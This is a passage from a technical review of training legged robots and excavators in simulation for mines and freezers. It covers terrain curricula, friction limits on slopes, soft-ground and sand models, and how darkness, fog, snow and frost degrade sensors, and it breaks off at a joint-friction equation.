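No set of terrain tiles covers everything in a mine, so a policy also needs to handle shapes it wasn't trained on. In *Keeping Jerk in Check*, Affonso, Angarola and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-legged robot with a depth camera on flat ground, stairs up and down, gaps, and obstacles to climb onto and off. They held out rough ground, slopes and scattered boxes for testing.

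Their curriculum is also partly random. After a success, a robot has an 80% chance of moving up and otherwise returns to a random easier level. After a failure, it moves down, with a 10% chance of going back to the start. The hardest stairs have 22 cm steps, and the widest gaps and highest obstacles measure 50 cm.

The new policy blends the outputs of several small networks based on camera input. In simulation, every policy in the comparison, including two that had no camera, succeeded in all 45 episodes on the unfamiliar rough ground. On the boxes, the new policy succeeded in 73% of episodes, compared with 20% for a set of specialist policies, each trained on one terrain, and 11% for a single network trained to copy the specialists. On real slopes, which were also absent from training, the robot succeeded in all ten trials.

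A developer could easily have guessed wrong about which of these terrains needed training. It takes little effort to check by leaving one type out of training at a time, as Affonso and colleagues did with three. The developer can then focus on the terrains the robot can't handle after training only on the others.

Joins between terrains also need testing, because a policy may handle a ramp and a rubble field separately but stumble where they meet. Affonso and colleagues linked the six training terrains with rough ground and a slope in one simulated course. The robot completed the course in 14 of 15 trials with the blended policy, 11 with the specialists and 8 with the copied network. In the specialist trials, the robot received the terrain type from a program. For the mine, the foot of each ramp is an obvious join to include in the training terrain.

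### Generated mines and scanned ones

Tiles give a walking policy ground to practise on, but an inspection robot also has to find its way through tunnels. In *SubTGraph*, Labra Caso, Nordström and colleagues (2026) published a program that generates whole underground worlds. The user chooses the number of levels, junctions, intersections and loops, and the program places these on a grid. It picks a random destination for each and draws a line to it, which is straight for a mine, gently curved for a natural cave and wavy for a lava tube. A shortest-path algorithm then turns each line into a chain of grid squares.

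The program fills every square with a matching three-dimensional piece, such as a corner, a corridor or a dead end. The pieces come from an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The simulated world also includes rock piles and surface textures.

Labra Caso and colleagues released 150 simulated worlds, with 50 each of mines, caves and lava tubes. The mines have three levels and a minimum length of 2 to 4 km. A modern home computer takes about 25 seconds to generate a mine and about two minutes to generate a lava tube. Running in a simulator, a mine occupies about 700 MB of graphics memory, a cave about 2 GB and a lava tube about 3.6 GB. Giving each of 8,000 training robots its own mine would take too much memory, but they could all share one, as Rudin and colleagues' robots share their tiles.

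So far, the published uses have tested mapping and route planning, not trained walking policies. In one test, a simulated drone flew through a lava tube while two programs estimated its position from lidar. In a vertical shaft, one program lost track of the drone, and the other kept a usable position but mapped the shaft wrongly. Finding such a failure in a real mine would have required permits and travel, and risked losing the drone.

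The worlds have two limitations for this purpose. They reuse the same pieces in different places, which can confuse software that recognises locations by their shape. They also do not reproduce any particular mine, so a developer who wants to simulate a specific one needs a scan of it.

Rudin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that training had become fast enough to customize a policy using a scan of the robot's workplace. To make the scan, a surveyor walks the route with a lidar, which records a cloud of points that software joins into a surface. Labra Caso and colleagues warn that these surfaces have the right overall shape but are noisy and very complex, so the developer has to clean and simplify them. This includes removing people and vehicles and filling holes where puddles reflected the laser away. Noise matters more when training a walking robot than when making a map, because a 2 cm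 error in the scan becomes a 2 cm bump in the simulated floor, even if the real floor is smooth.

The developer can then cut the surface into patches and use them as training tiles. A policy trained only on these patches may come to depend on the exact positions of stones that loaders will later move. Mirroring the patches, tilting them slightly and scattering extra rocks on them makes this less likely.

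A developer can also use a scan to set the terrain generator, by calculating the slope and roughness of every patch and counting how often each combination occurs. Suppose the deployment distribution for terrain shape is 70% nearly level ground, 25% ramps of 8 to 12°, and 5% rubble with stones up to 15 cm high along the mine's route. Rubble, like other rare hazards, should then make up more than 5% of training.

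A scan does not record friction, or whether a stone will move when the robot steps on it. For example, a concrete floor and an icy one can produce identical scans.

### Friction and the steepest possible slope

A simple calculation gives the least friction a robot needs on a ramp. Suppose a robot of mass $m$ stands on a slope at angle $\theta$. Gravity pulls it down the slope with a force of $mg\sin\theta$ and presses it against the surface with $mg\cos\theta$. Friction can resist with at most $\mu$ times the pressing force, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The robot stays in place only if

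$$\mu mg\cos\theta\ \ge\ mg\sin\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu\ge\tan\theta$$

On a 10° ramp, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.18. Mass cancels out, so a lighter robot has no advantage, and no policy that relies on friction alone can overcome this limit.

Walking takes more grip than standing. To accelerate uphill at a rate $a$, the robot needs

$$\mu\ge\tan\theta+\frac{a}{g\cos\theta}$$

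Accelerating at 1 m/s² on the same ramp raises the requirement to 0.28. A real robot needs a margin above these figures because its legs also push forwards, backwards and sideways within each step, even when its body moves at a steady speed.

The friction ranges used in training are mostly far above the values for ice. In *PDM*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5 m humanoid with separate friction coefficients for a foot that is holding and one that is sliding. The table compares their range with others and gives the steepest slope on which a robot could stand at each range's lowest friction.

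| Work | Friction coefficient in training | Steepest slope at the lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.25 | 27° |
| Naik and colleagues | 0.6 to 1.0 | 31° |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 to 1.6 holding, 0.3 to 1.2 sliding | 17° |
| Huang and colleagues | Apparently 0.3 to 1.0 | 17° |

Rubber on ice typically has a friction coefficient of about 0.1 when the ice is wet and close to melting, and perhaps 0.2 or more when it is cold and dry. These figures are rough because friction also depends on the rubber, the load and the speed. At 0.1, a robot can't stand on a slope steeper than about 6°. None of the friction ranges in the table goes as low as 0.1.

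Measurements of how well robot feet grip frosted freezer floors are hard to find, so the company needs to run its own drag tests, both in the aisles and near the door. The doorway may be the most slippery spot because warm air reaches the frost there, and ice near its melting point is usually more slippery than ice at −25 °C.

Lowering the bottom of the friction range without also reducing the slopes can make some slopes too slippery to stand on. In Rudin and colleagues' training, the steepest slope is 25°, which requires a friction coefficient of 0.47, and the lowest friction is 0.5, so a robot can stand on every slope they generate. If a developer drew friction evenly from 0.05 to 1.0 and slopes evenly from 0 to 25°, a robot couldn't stand still in about 19% of the simulated worlds. The policy would learn little about climbing from those episodes and might become too cautious elsewhere.

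A curriculum partly solves this problem. If each robot keeps the same friction while its slope level changes, a robot on ice stops advancing once the slopes get too steep for it. Otherwise, the developer can draw the friction first and then choose a slope that is feasible at that friction. The operating envelope should list the slopes that remain impossible as places where the robot must not go.

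### Patches of ice

A freezer floor usually has ice in patches, but training programs often use one friction value for the whole run. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set friction once in each simulated world, when the program starts. With constant low friction, a policy can settle into short, careful steps. A robot crossing dry concrete doesn't need those steps until one foot lands on frost and slides while the other three still grip.

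Even a small amount of ice causes many such slips. If ice covers 1% of the floor and the robot puts a foot down eight times a second (both assumed), a foot lands on ice about once every 12 seconds. Real ice tends to be clustered, so the robot may walk for minutes without a slip and then have several feet on ice at once.

To simulate patches of ice, a developer can divide the floor into areas with different friction, or change the friction of each foot according to where it lands. Setting friction separately for each foot matters because a robot with one foot on ice tends to twist in a way that it doesn't with all four feet on ice.

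The wet-vinyl experiment by Naik and colleagues is the closest of these tests to an icy floor. The robot fell three times in ten trials with the fixed-friction policy and never with the one trained on varied friction. The researchers replayed the same sequence of commands in every trial and alternated between the policies in case the wet sheet changed over time. All three falls happened while the robot was walking forwards, but it slipped with both policies when walking backwards.

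The paper doesn't report the friction coefficient of the wet vinyl. If it was around 0.5, the policy trained on varied friction was just outside its training range, but if it was 0.2, the policy was far outside it, and the result would be more encouraging for use in a freezer. Measuring the sheet with a force gauge would have taken a few minutes and made the result much more useful.

Training on varied friction also helped a little on slopes. In the lunar replica, the robot crossed the incline in some trials and fell in others, though its policy had never trained on a slope. The policy trained on slopes followed a fixed schedule instead of an adaptive one. It trained for 200 million steps on flat ground, then in three stages of 50 million steps each, with slopes of up to 10°, 15° and 20°. With this policy, the robot also walked over inclined planks and grassy hills outdoors.

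### Why soft ground is different

In a simulator with rigid ground, a foot stops when it reaches the surface, and the ground pushes back as hard as necessary. On snow, sand or mud, the foot keeps sinking, and support builds up as it goes deeper. The leg therefore takes the robot's weight later and lower than it did in simulation. The ground may also slide away when the leg pushes backwards, and it keeps the footprint instead of springing back.

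How much this matters depends on the robot. Naik and colleagues trained a policy for a small four-legged robot only on flat, rigid ground with varied friction, and the robot crossed sand, grass and pebbles without falling. Singh and colleagues trained a policy for HRP-5P, a heavy humanoid, on ground that was uneven but rigid. The robot failed within a few steps on a soft mat in all five trials.

Singh and colleagues simulated softer ground in MuJoCo, which treats each contact as a spring with a damper. They varied the contact's time constant, which controls how quickly the spring pushes the foot back out, from 0.02 to 0.4. For a fixed mass and damping ratio, stiffness falls with the square of the time constant, so the softest setting is about 400 times less stiff than the hardest. They chose the range by trial and error, watching how the simulated feet behaved.

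The policy first learned to walk on a flat, hard floor, then continued training on ground whose softness changed about every half second, with bumps of up to 4 cm. To vary the bumps with little computation, the program raised and lowered one height map through a flat floor, so that more or less of it stuck out. It did not move the bumps while both feet were on the ground, because a rising floor would have thrown the robot upwards.

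The real robot succeeded in six of nine indoor trials on mats, foam and blocks. One failure came from an overcautious safety limit on the ankles. The other two happened when the robot was standing on a slope, which it had never done in training, or stepping over something higher than 4 cm. Outdoors, it walked about 25 m on a paved street and 30 m on a lawn without falling.

A policy trained only on the softest ground could cross both the mat and small rigid obstacles, but on an ordinary hard floor the robot twisted its ankles in a way the researchers call dangerous. They ran only one trial with this policy, but the result suggests that a company that wants one policy for both a muddy mine and a concrete freezer floor needs to train it on hard ground as well as soft.

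### Models of sand and other grains

A spring models sand poorly because it pushes back up when the foot lifts and leaves no footprint. Simulating every grain would be more accurate, but it can take days of computing for one second of movement, according to *MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning therefore needs a formula that gives the force directly.

Choi and colleagues used such a model for a four-legged robot, Raibo, in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* (Science Robotics, 2023). By changing the model's parameters, they could represent anything from soft beach sand to asphalt. Raibo ran along a beach at about 3 m/s, even though its feet sank completely into the sand.

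Luo and colleagues extend this kind of model to the large, flat feet of a humanoid. When a foot presses into sand, the grains beneath it jam together into a cone that moves down with the foot. If $h$ is the depth, $v$ is the downward speed and $m_A$ is the mass of the jammed grains, the upward force is, in simplified form,

$$F=F_g(h)+c_d\,\frac{dm_A}{dh}\,v^2+m_A\frac{dv}{dt}$$

The term $F_g(h)$ is the force on the foot when it presses in slowly, and it grows with depth. The next term, scaled by $c_d$, comes from setting more grains in motion as the cone grows. It grows with the square of the speed, so a foot that lands twice as fast meets four times as much of this resistance. The last term is the force that changes the speed of the grains already moving with the foot.

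Earlier models for four-legged robots spread the force evenly over the foot. A humanoid often lands on its heel or one edge of its foot, which then sinks further than the rest and tips the ankle. Luo and colleagues therefore divide the foot surface into 154 small elements, each about 2 cm across and with its own cone. Another part of the program calculates the sideways forces, limits each element's friction and makes the elements move together as one solid foot. A further force resists sliding and grows with the element's depth and the distance it has ploughed through the ground.

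The researchers report more robust and efficient walking than with earlier methods. Their robot walked on polyurethane foam of several densities, inferring the terrain from its own motion and adapting when the stiffness changed abruptly. Foam is convenient for testing because researchers can look up its density, but it springs back, so success on it is only indirect evidence that the robot can walk on sand or snow.

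The company's four-legged robot has small feet, so the simpler assumption of even pressure may be good enough. But the company lacks the right parameters for its mine. It could press a robot foot into the mud with a force gauge, both slowly and quickly, and record the force at each centimetre of depth. If 50 N pushes the foot down 1 cm in one place and 6 cm in another, the training range should include both.

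Neither spring models nor grain models describe every kind of soft ground. Wet mud pulls on a foot as it lifts, but the formula only includes forces from pushing in. Snow can have a crust that supports the robot for several steps and then breaks. Snow also packs down, so the tenth robot along a path walks on different ground from the first.

The sand model doesn't suit broken rock, because it assumes grains much smaller than the foot, and a stone in the mine may be larger than the foot. A fixed height map gives the rubble a realistic shape, but its stones never roll or tip. Simulating each loose stone as a separate object would fix that, but it requires calculating many more contacts. A compromise that takes less computation is to keep the stones fixed and occasionally let the surface under one foot drop by a few centimetres or lose most of its friction. The developer can set how often this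 happens based on the slips recorded on a trial walk.

### Digging machines

An excavator works on the ground itself, so its simulator has to model how soil breaks, moves and piles up. *TERA* (Aluckal, Lal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a simulator, built with Unity, a game engine, and AGX Dynamics, a commercial physics engine. It stores undisturbed soil as a three-dimensional grid in which each cell has a mass, a soil type and a degree of compaction. When the bucket cuts in, the program uses the angle of the cutting edge and the strength of the soil to calculate how much breaks loose. It then turns that soil into moving particles and leaves a hole in the grid. The simulation can run in real time because it models only disturbed soil as particles.

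The simulated soil also affects driving. Aluckal and colleagues set the stiffness to 6.5 MPa for dirt, 4.6 for gravel and 4 for sand, and the simulated excavator slowed sharply as it sank into the sand. They also recorded a driver's joystick commands on a real 4-tonne excavator and replayed them in simulation. The real machine travelled 57.4 m and the simulated one 50.5 m, about 12% less. The two paths typically differed by 1.4 m, though part of that could be error in the satellite positions, which were accurate to about 0.75 m. The researchers expect that adjusting the soil settings to the site would reduce the difference.

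*Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (Molaei, Heravi and Ghabcheloo, 2025) uses the same physics engine to train a policy for a harder job, scooping up a single large rock lying on soil. The simulated excavator weighs 66 tonnes. The policy receives the positions of the rock, the bucket and the goal, the position, speed and force of each joint, and the tilt of the cab. It sets the speeds of three joints. In training, the rock had one of two shapes, and its density and starting position varied, but the soil was always the same type of cohesive dirt.

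The policy succeeded in nine of ten episodes under training conditions, eight of ten with new rock shapes and seven of ten with new soils. A decline is expected as conditions move away from training, but with ten episodes per test, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance. A few hundred episodes would be enough to tell whether the decline is real.

The researchers tested the policy only in simulation, where the joints follow commands instantly. A real excavator's hydraulics respond late, which matters when a policy has to slow the bucket gently to avoid throwing the rock out. TERA imitates the response of real joints with a curve fitted to measurements, but it too leaves out the hydraulic fluid and the friction between the links. The simulated soil is probably more accurate than the joints, since Molaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AGX-based simulation reproduced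 digging forces and soil movement to within 10% to 25%.

### The cost of more detailed ground

The training compute figures reported below come from different robots, tasks and computers, so they give only a rough idea of how much compute each terrain model adds.

| Terrain model | Reported cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid tiles, Rudin and colleagues | Under 20 minutes on one graphics card | Sinking, moving stones, changes in grip within an episode |
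| Rigid tiles seen through a depth camera, Affonso and colleagues | About 72 hours on four graphics cards | Sinking and moving stones |
| Springy, uneven ground, Singh and colleagues | About 20 hours on a 32-core processor | Footprints, ground that flows like sand |
| Sand model with a divided foot, Luo and colleagues | Forces on 154 elements; finer divisions made training too slow | Mud that sticks, crusts, stones larger than the elements |
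| Soil grid with particles, Molaei and colleagues | About 17 hours for 15 million steps | Delays in the hydraulics |

Naik and colleagues trained on flat, rigid ground at about 380,000 steps per second, including the program's startup time. Molaei and colleagues trained at about 245 steps per second, a speed at which the 250 million steps Naik and colleagues used would take 12 days. Much of the difference comes from running thousands of robots at once on a graphics card, which is easier with rigid ground. In TERA, the soil calculations run on two processor threads however many excavators there are, and the simulation slows down considerably when the excavators dig up a lot of soil.

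Training with a depth camera also takes a lot of computing. Affonso and colleagues' training used hundreds of times as many graphics-card hours as Rudin and colleagues', though some of that came from larger networks and longer training. A robot that can feel its way over the ground without a camera may need much less computing to train.

For the freezer, the company needs to simulate only a flat, rigid floor with patches of different friction, which adds almost nothing to the cost. For the mine, it can train mainly on rigid ramps and rubble, then continue for a shorter time on soft ground, as Singh and colleagues did. Before adding that second phase, it should test the policy trained on rigid terrain on a few square metres of the mine's own mud, with the robot on a safety line. A light four-legged robot may cross the mud without training on soft ground.

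## What do darkness, dust, fog and frost do to a robot's sensors?

Ordinary cameras don't work in darkness, and thick fog or dust blocks both cameras and lidar. Radar works in all these conditions but gives a much coarser picture. Sensors inside the robot, such as gyroscopes and joint encoders, don't need a view of the surroundings, although their readings can shift with temperature. Developers can train a policy on simulated versions of these faults. Most recent work does this for depth cameras, which record a distance for each pixel.

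### How each condition corrupts a sensor

In dim light, a camera must either amplify a weak signal, which also amplifies the noise, or collect light for longer, which blurs the image when the robot moves. If the robot turns at 60° per second during a 30-millisecond exposure, the image smears by almost 2°.

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness doesn't affect it. In *Lunar Rover Cargo Transport*, Krawciw, Olmedo and colleagues (2026) tested a one-tonne rover at night at −3 to −6 °C, with a spotlight imitating the low sun at the Moon's south pole. Operators first drove the rover along a route by remote control in short segments, which took about two hours. The rover then used lidar to repeat the route by itself in under 11 minutes.

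Fog weakens a laser pulse on its way to an object and again on its way back. The returning power $P$ from an object at distance $R$ is roughly

$$P(R)\propto\frac{e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. If people can see 10 m, $\alpha$ is 0.3 per metre. A wall 5 m away then returns about 5% of the power it would return in clear air, and a wall 10 m away returns only 0.25%. Dust weakens the pulse in the same way. Both also reflect some light straight back, so a cloud can look like a solid obstacle. Radar waves are a few millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, and mostly pass through.

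In *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues (2026) compared combinations of sensors in several difficult places. They flew a drone by hand through a partly unlit road tunnel and over a frozen lake, and carried a sensor unit through a university campus and a fog-filled room. The table gives the average position error of their own software with each combination. Every combination includes an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures turning speed and acceleration. They counted an error above 5% of the distance travelled as a failure.

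| Sensors used with the IMU | Dark tunnel, 1,444 m | Frozen lake, 826 m | Campus with fog, 670 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 7.2 m | 18.7 m | Failed |
| Radar | Failed | 10.2 m | 14.1 m |
| Camera | Failed | 7.7 m | Failed |
| Lidar and radar | 7.1 m | 10.6 m | 7.3 m |

In the foggy room, the lidar returned almost no points and the camera images were useless. Two other published programs that combine radar with lidar also failed there, so adding radar does not guarantee success. On the lake, a different camera program had the smallest error, at 2.0 m. Lidar did worse partly because beams that hit the ice at a shallow angle came back noisy or not at all. A patch of clear ice on a freezer floor could therefore look like missing ground to the robot.

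### Condensation and drifting calibration

Moisture condenses on any surface colder than the dew point of the surrounding air. On the company's 11 °C loading dock, at an assumed humidity of 70%, the dew point is about 6 °C. The lens window of a robot arriving from the freezer is at about −25 °C, so frost forms on it at once and later melts.

If the window warms with a time constant of 10 minutes (also assumed), it passes 0 °C after about 12 minutes and the dew point after about 19. If the robot spends 20 minutes of each hour on the dock, its camera would be blocked for nearly the whole visit. A small heater that keeps the window above 6 °C prevents this and takes far less effort than training a policy to cope with it.

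Temperature also shifts the zero point of a gyroscope, so it measures a slow turn even when the robot is standing still. An uncorrected error of 0.01° per second would put a robot walking 100 m at 0.5 m/s off by 2° in heading and about 1.7 m to one side. Accelerometers drift too, which affects the gravity direction that a walking policy receives. The robot can correct the gyroscope by standing still for a few seconds and subtracting the average reading, but it has to repeat this as it warms or cools.

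### A year in a subarctic forest

*One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of sensors in cold places. Over 12 months, the team repeatedly ran a half-tonne wheeled robot along six routes in Quebec's Montmorency Forest, in temperatures from −34 to 25 °C. The routes were between 300 m and 2.2 km long, and the robot recorded 64 km of data. It carried cameras, a 128-beam lidar, a radar and an IMU, and the team fitted it with tracks for the deepest snow.

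People drove the robot on most runs. The researchers later fed the recordings to nine programs that estimate a robot's position, so a program's failure usually had no physical consequence. Several programs use place matching, which corrects the estimated route when the robot returns somewhere it has been before. In the table, drift is the position error as a share of distance traveled, averaged over stretches of 100 to 300 m.

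| Program | Main sensors | Average drift | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and IMU baseline | Wheel encoders, IMU | 3.6% | Wheel slip on winter climbs |
| KISS-SLAM | Lidar | Under 1% before place matching | Place matching made it slightly worse |
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar, IMU | 1.4% | Stopped early in some map tests |
| WILN | Lidar, wheels, IMU | Below the baseline | One crash from a number overflow; large errors on a summer map in winter |
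| Radar Teach and Repeat | Radar, gyroscope | Above the baseline | 17% of runs failed, mostly at a creek crossing |
| Navtech-Radar-SLAM | Radar | 13% before place matching, about 57% after | Thousands of false place matches |
| cuVSLAM | Stereo camera | 8.7% | Far fewer usable points on snow |
| DROID-SLAM | Stereo camera | Over 13% | Failed at night |
| ORB-SLAM3 | Stereo camera, IMU | About 26% before place matching, 4% after | Lost its position on older maps |

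The averages leave out runs that ended early, which makes programs that often fail look better than they are. The paper also gives two different figures for how much place matching helped ORB-SLAM3, and the table uses the larger.

The simplest program, which works without a view of the surroundings, did better on average than every camera and radar program. Only lidar consistently improved on it. The radar failed at the creek because it scans in a flat plane, so when the robot pitched downhill, one side of the scan hit the ground and the other pointed at the sky.

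Winter hurt the camera programs most. They follow distinctive points from one image to the next, and points on the nearby ground are the most useful for judging how far the robot has moved. For ORB-SLAM3, the lower half of the image held 56% of these points in summer and 1.8% in winter, because fresh snow is almost featureless. For cuVSLAM, the share fell from 74.5% to 0.8%. With fewer than 50 points per image, cuVSLAM misjudged distance by over 7%, compared with under 1% when it had more than 175. Ploughed roads and the robot's own tracks gave the programs points to follow. A frosted freezer floor may cause the same trouble as fresh snow, though racks and labels should help.

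Boxan and colleagues also tested five of the programs on maps from other dates. Neither camera program could follow a map made on a different day, even in the same season. ORB-SLAM3 lost its position within 100 m, and cuVSLAM couldn't start. The radar program usually failed at the start when either the map or the new data came from winter. 2Fast-2Lamaa did best, and WILN finished most runs but had an error of 44.5% with winter data on a summer map.

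The field notes describe problems that positioning software could not fix. Battery modules failed three times, ending the outing each time. The researchers attribute the failures to unusual temperatures combined with vibration. On tracks in winter, the robot used about twice as much power as on wheels in summer. At −25 °C, one camera's automatic exposure failed and all its images came out too bright.

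Snow partly immobilized the robot 62 times, mostly on climbs during one January outing after heavy snowfall. Once snow reached the underside of the body, the tracks lost contact with the ground and spun. Snow depth alone didn't predict when the robot would lose traction, since it crossed 40 cm of fresh snow in November but its wheels spun in a similar depth of wet snow in April.

### Following an old map through deep snow

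In March 2025, many of the same researchers had the robot drive itself using teach and repeat, in which a person drives a route once while the robot makes a map, and the robot then follows that path alone. The tests in *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (Boxan, Krawciw and colleagues, 2025) used a 570 m route under about a metre of snow, with maps made a few days, 44 days and 113 days earlier. The researchers first packed the trail with a snowmobile.

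With radar and the newest map, the robot drove the whole route by itself. With the January map, it drove 91.8% autonomously and never lost its position, but a person had to take over where drifts had made the old path too difficult. With the snow-free November map, the reported rate is 84.1%, apparently for only the part attempted, because the run is listed as 218 m of a 577 m route. The robot got stuck at a sharp turn and could not find its position again after a person moved it, so the team cancelled the run. The robot had wheels when it learned the route but now had tracks, which couldn't turn on the spot in deep snow.

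Lidar handled the old maps better, but failed with the November map where snowbanks had grown to 3 m. The researchers fixed this by discarding every point less than 1.5 m above the sensor, which left the treetops to match. Lidar success rates are unavailable because the robot's battery ran out and corrupted the logs.

Even without seasons, a freezer changes as pallets come and go, and loaders reshape a mine. As the lidar fix suggests, a simple precaution in both places is to match the map against things that don't move, such as the upper racks or the tunnel roof.

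### A mine robot with no learned navigation

A company can also avoid part of the training problem by using ordinary software instead of learning where it is sufficient. In *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines*, Gao and Awuah-Offei (2026) sent Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot through an experimental mine in Missouri, where the passages were 2 to 4 m wide and completely dark beyond the entrance. They did not use Spot's cameras and added a 16-beam lidar, an inertial measurement unit and a small computer limited to 40 W.

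The software estimates the robot's motion from the lidar and IMU, then corrects that estimate against a map that a person made by steering the robot through the mine once. It sorts the lidar points into ground and obstacles, plans a path around the obstacles, and sends Spot a walking speed and a turning speed. None of these steps uses a trained network.

| Target | Shortest route | Average distance walked | Average time | Successes |
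|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the entrance | 11.2 m | 13.1 m | 27 s | 5 of 5 |
| Past a junction | 18.1 m | 25.5 m | 60 s | 5 of 5 |
| Deep in the mine | 34.9 m | 51.3 m | 127 s | 5 of 5 |
| Back to the entrance from five different places | 35.1 m on average | 53.5 m | 131 s | 5 of 5 |

Spot walked 717 m in all and stopped an average of 25 cm from its target. The researchers estimated that without the map's corrections, the position error on the two longer routes would have grown past the 1 m they allowed.

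The result is good evidence that a robot can find its way through a dark mine without learned navigation, though twenty successes are compatible with a failure rate of one in ten. The tests were also fairly easy. The floor rose or fell by at most about 30 cm over a route, the top speed was 0.5 m/s, and the team cleared the mine of people apart from an observer at each target. The software can't handle moving obstacles and may need different settings in another mine, and thick dust would block the robot's lidar.

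Spot's built-in controller did the walking, so the experiment avoids the training problem only for navigation. The company could divide the work the same way, using conventional software to choose the route and a learned policy to move the legs. Sensor faults would then matter less in training, because a policy that only has to keep the robot balanced may not need a camera.

### Putting sensor faults into training

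If the policy uses a depth camera, the simulator computes a perfect depth image and then adds faults to it. The developer has to choose how severe each fault is and how long it lasts.

| Fault at the site | Change in the simulator | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Dust or fog in the air | Distant points vanish and false ones appear nearby | Density fixed for an episode, affected points redrawn in every frame |
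| Frost or dirt on the lens | Part of the image is blank or blurred | The whole episode |
| Darkness | More noise and motion blur | Until the robot reaches a lit area |
| Temperature drift | Constant offset in the gyroscope reading | The whole episode |
| Overloaded computer or loose cable | Frames arrive late or not at all | From one frame to several seconds |

A policy trained only with noise that changes at every step is unprepared for a cold gyroscope's constant offset, because it can average out the noise but not the offset. To simulate fog, the developer can pick a random visibility for each episode, use the lidar formula to calculate the returning power, and delete points that fall below the sensor's detection limit. The robot also keeps moving before it can respond to new sensor data. In the mine, a lidar scan typically took 176 milliseconds to affect Spot's speed command, during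 which the robot could walk 9 cm.

*CAP* (2026) trains a Unitree G1 humanoid with five image faults: fine noise, scattered bad pixels, blocked patches, errors along the edges of objects, and complete loss of the image. The faults get worse as the robot succeeds, like the terrain levels described earlier. *StairMaster* (2026) adds the errors a stereo camera makes when matching its two images, and random shifts that imitate the jolt of each footstep. *DPL* (2025) also adds shadows where the robot's own body blocks the view.

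It is hard to know whether simulated sensor faults resemble real ones. To address this, *Now You See That* (2026) trains a network on simulated and real depth images to make simulated images look real. The researchers use the altered images only to test policies, which keeps the test separate from the faults used in training.

Other developers leave the training unchanged and clean up the real images. *DAWN* (2026) notes that camera-based methods for agile walking commonly train on clean depth images and rely on hand-tuned filters when the robot is deployed. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) replaces the camera's depth image with one that a network estimates from the two stereo views. This removes noise and fills gaps, but it can't recover much from a lens covered in frost.

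Few studies have directly measured how much training on degraded images helps real robots. *VisualMimic* (2025) comes closest. It covers parts of the simulated images with random rectangles, and it tilts the simulated camera by up to 5° because the camera on the real G1 robot moves slightly. The real robot became unstable when it was trained without the rectangles, but the paper gives no failure rate.

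In *CAP*'s simulated tests, the success rate with badly corrupted images was 97.9% after training on the faults and 89.2% without it. With clean images it was 99.6% either way, so the extra training did not reduce success on them. I expect similar results for dust and fog, but there seem to be no published tests of walking policies trained on simulated dust or fog.

### Is it safer to ignore a failing camera?

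Bad camera images don't affect a policy that never uses a camera. *VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such "blind" policies as very robust but slower, and often needing to bump into the terrain before they adapt to it. A compromise is to use the camera while it works and ignore it when it fails.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, trained a Unitree Go2 to do this. They first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation with an accurate height map, and hid the map at random so that the teacher also learned to walk without it. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher using a depth camera. The student compresses its camera images into a set of numbers describing the terrain. For each number it predicts a value $\hat z$ and an uncertainty $\ell$, and training minimizes the average of

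$$\tfrac12\big[(z-\hat z)^2e^{-\ell}+\ell\big]$$

where $z$ is the teacher's value. A high $\ell$ reduces the penalty for a large error but adds a penalty of its own, so it pays only when the images are a poor guide. Another small network uses the uncertainty to calculate a reliability score between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, the program replaces all the camera information with zeros, and it restores the information only once the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the thresholds stops the robot from switching back and forth.

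In simulations with severe image faults, the robot crossed rough ground, slopes and stairs in 95% to 100% of trials. Without the uncertainty and the switch, it succeeded in 73% to 96%. When the teacher was never trained without its map, the robot failed every trial on every terrain. Most of the protection therefore came from training without the map, and the switch added less.

Wang and colleagues then covered the real robot's camera, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it and corrupted its images in software. The robot kept walking on flat ground and stairs in every condition except strong artificial motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in 60% of trials at 0.5 m/s and 40% at 1 m/s. They tested only the complete method on the real robot, so these results don't show how much each part helped.

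Switching the camera off can waste information. *CAP* instead trains a network to rebuild a clean depth image from a damaged one, and its policy always uses both that network and the body's sensors. In simulation with corrupted images, this policy succeeded in over 97% of trials on platforms, gaps and hurdles, while a policy that switched to blind walking failed every time. The comparison favours *CAP* somewhat, because the switching policy had trained with only mild noise.

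The real G1 robot succeeded in all 20 trials with a clear camera and 19 of 20 with a partly covered one. With the camera fully covered, it succeeded in all five trials on stairs and none of the 15 on platforms, gaps and mixed courses. Without the camera, the robot can find the next stair by touch, but it can't detect a gap before stepping into it.

Blind walking is therefore a reasonable fallback on the freezer's flat floor, but it is dangerous near the edge of the loading dock or an open shaft in the mine. A blind robot can also walk into somebody, even if it keeps its balance. The company should train the policy to stay upright without a camera, but the robot should use that ability only to slow down and stop unless another sensor can still detect people and drops.

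## How are the simulator's ranges chosen?

Once a developer knows which settings matter, each one needs a range of values for training. A setting may need a range because its true value is unknown, as with the friction in a particular robot's knee, or because the value changes while the robot works, as floor friction does between dry concrete and frost. Measuring the knee's friction can narrow its range almost to a single number, but the range for floor friction must still cover both dry concrete and frost.

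Researchers disagree about how wide the ranges should be, mostly for settings that describe the robot itself. Some measure those settings carefully and hardly vary them, while others vary them widely and skip most of the measuring. Cold makes the choice harder because it causes joint friction and battery resistance to change during a shift.

### Fitting the simulator to a real robot

System identification means measuring a real robot and fitting the simulator's settings to the measurements. A simple model of one joint is

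$$I\,\frac{d\omega}{dt}=\tau-d\,\omega-\tau_C\,\mathrm{sign}(\omega)$$

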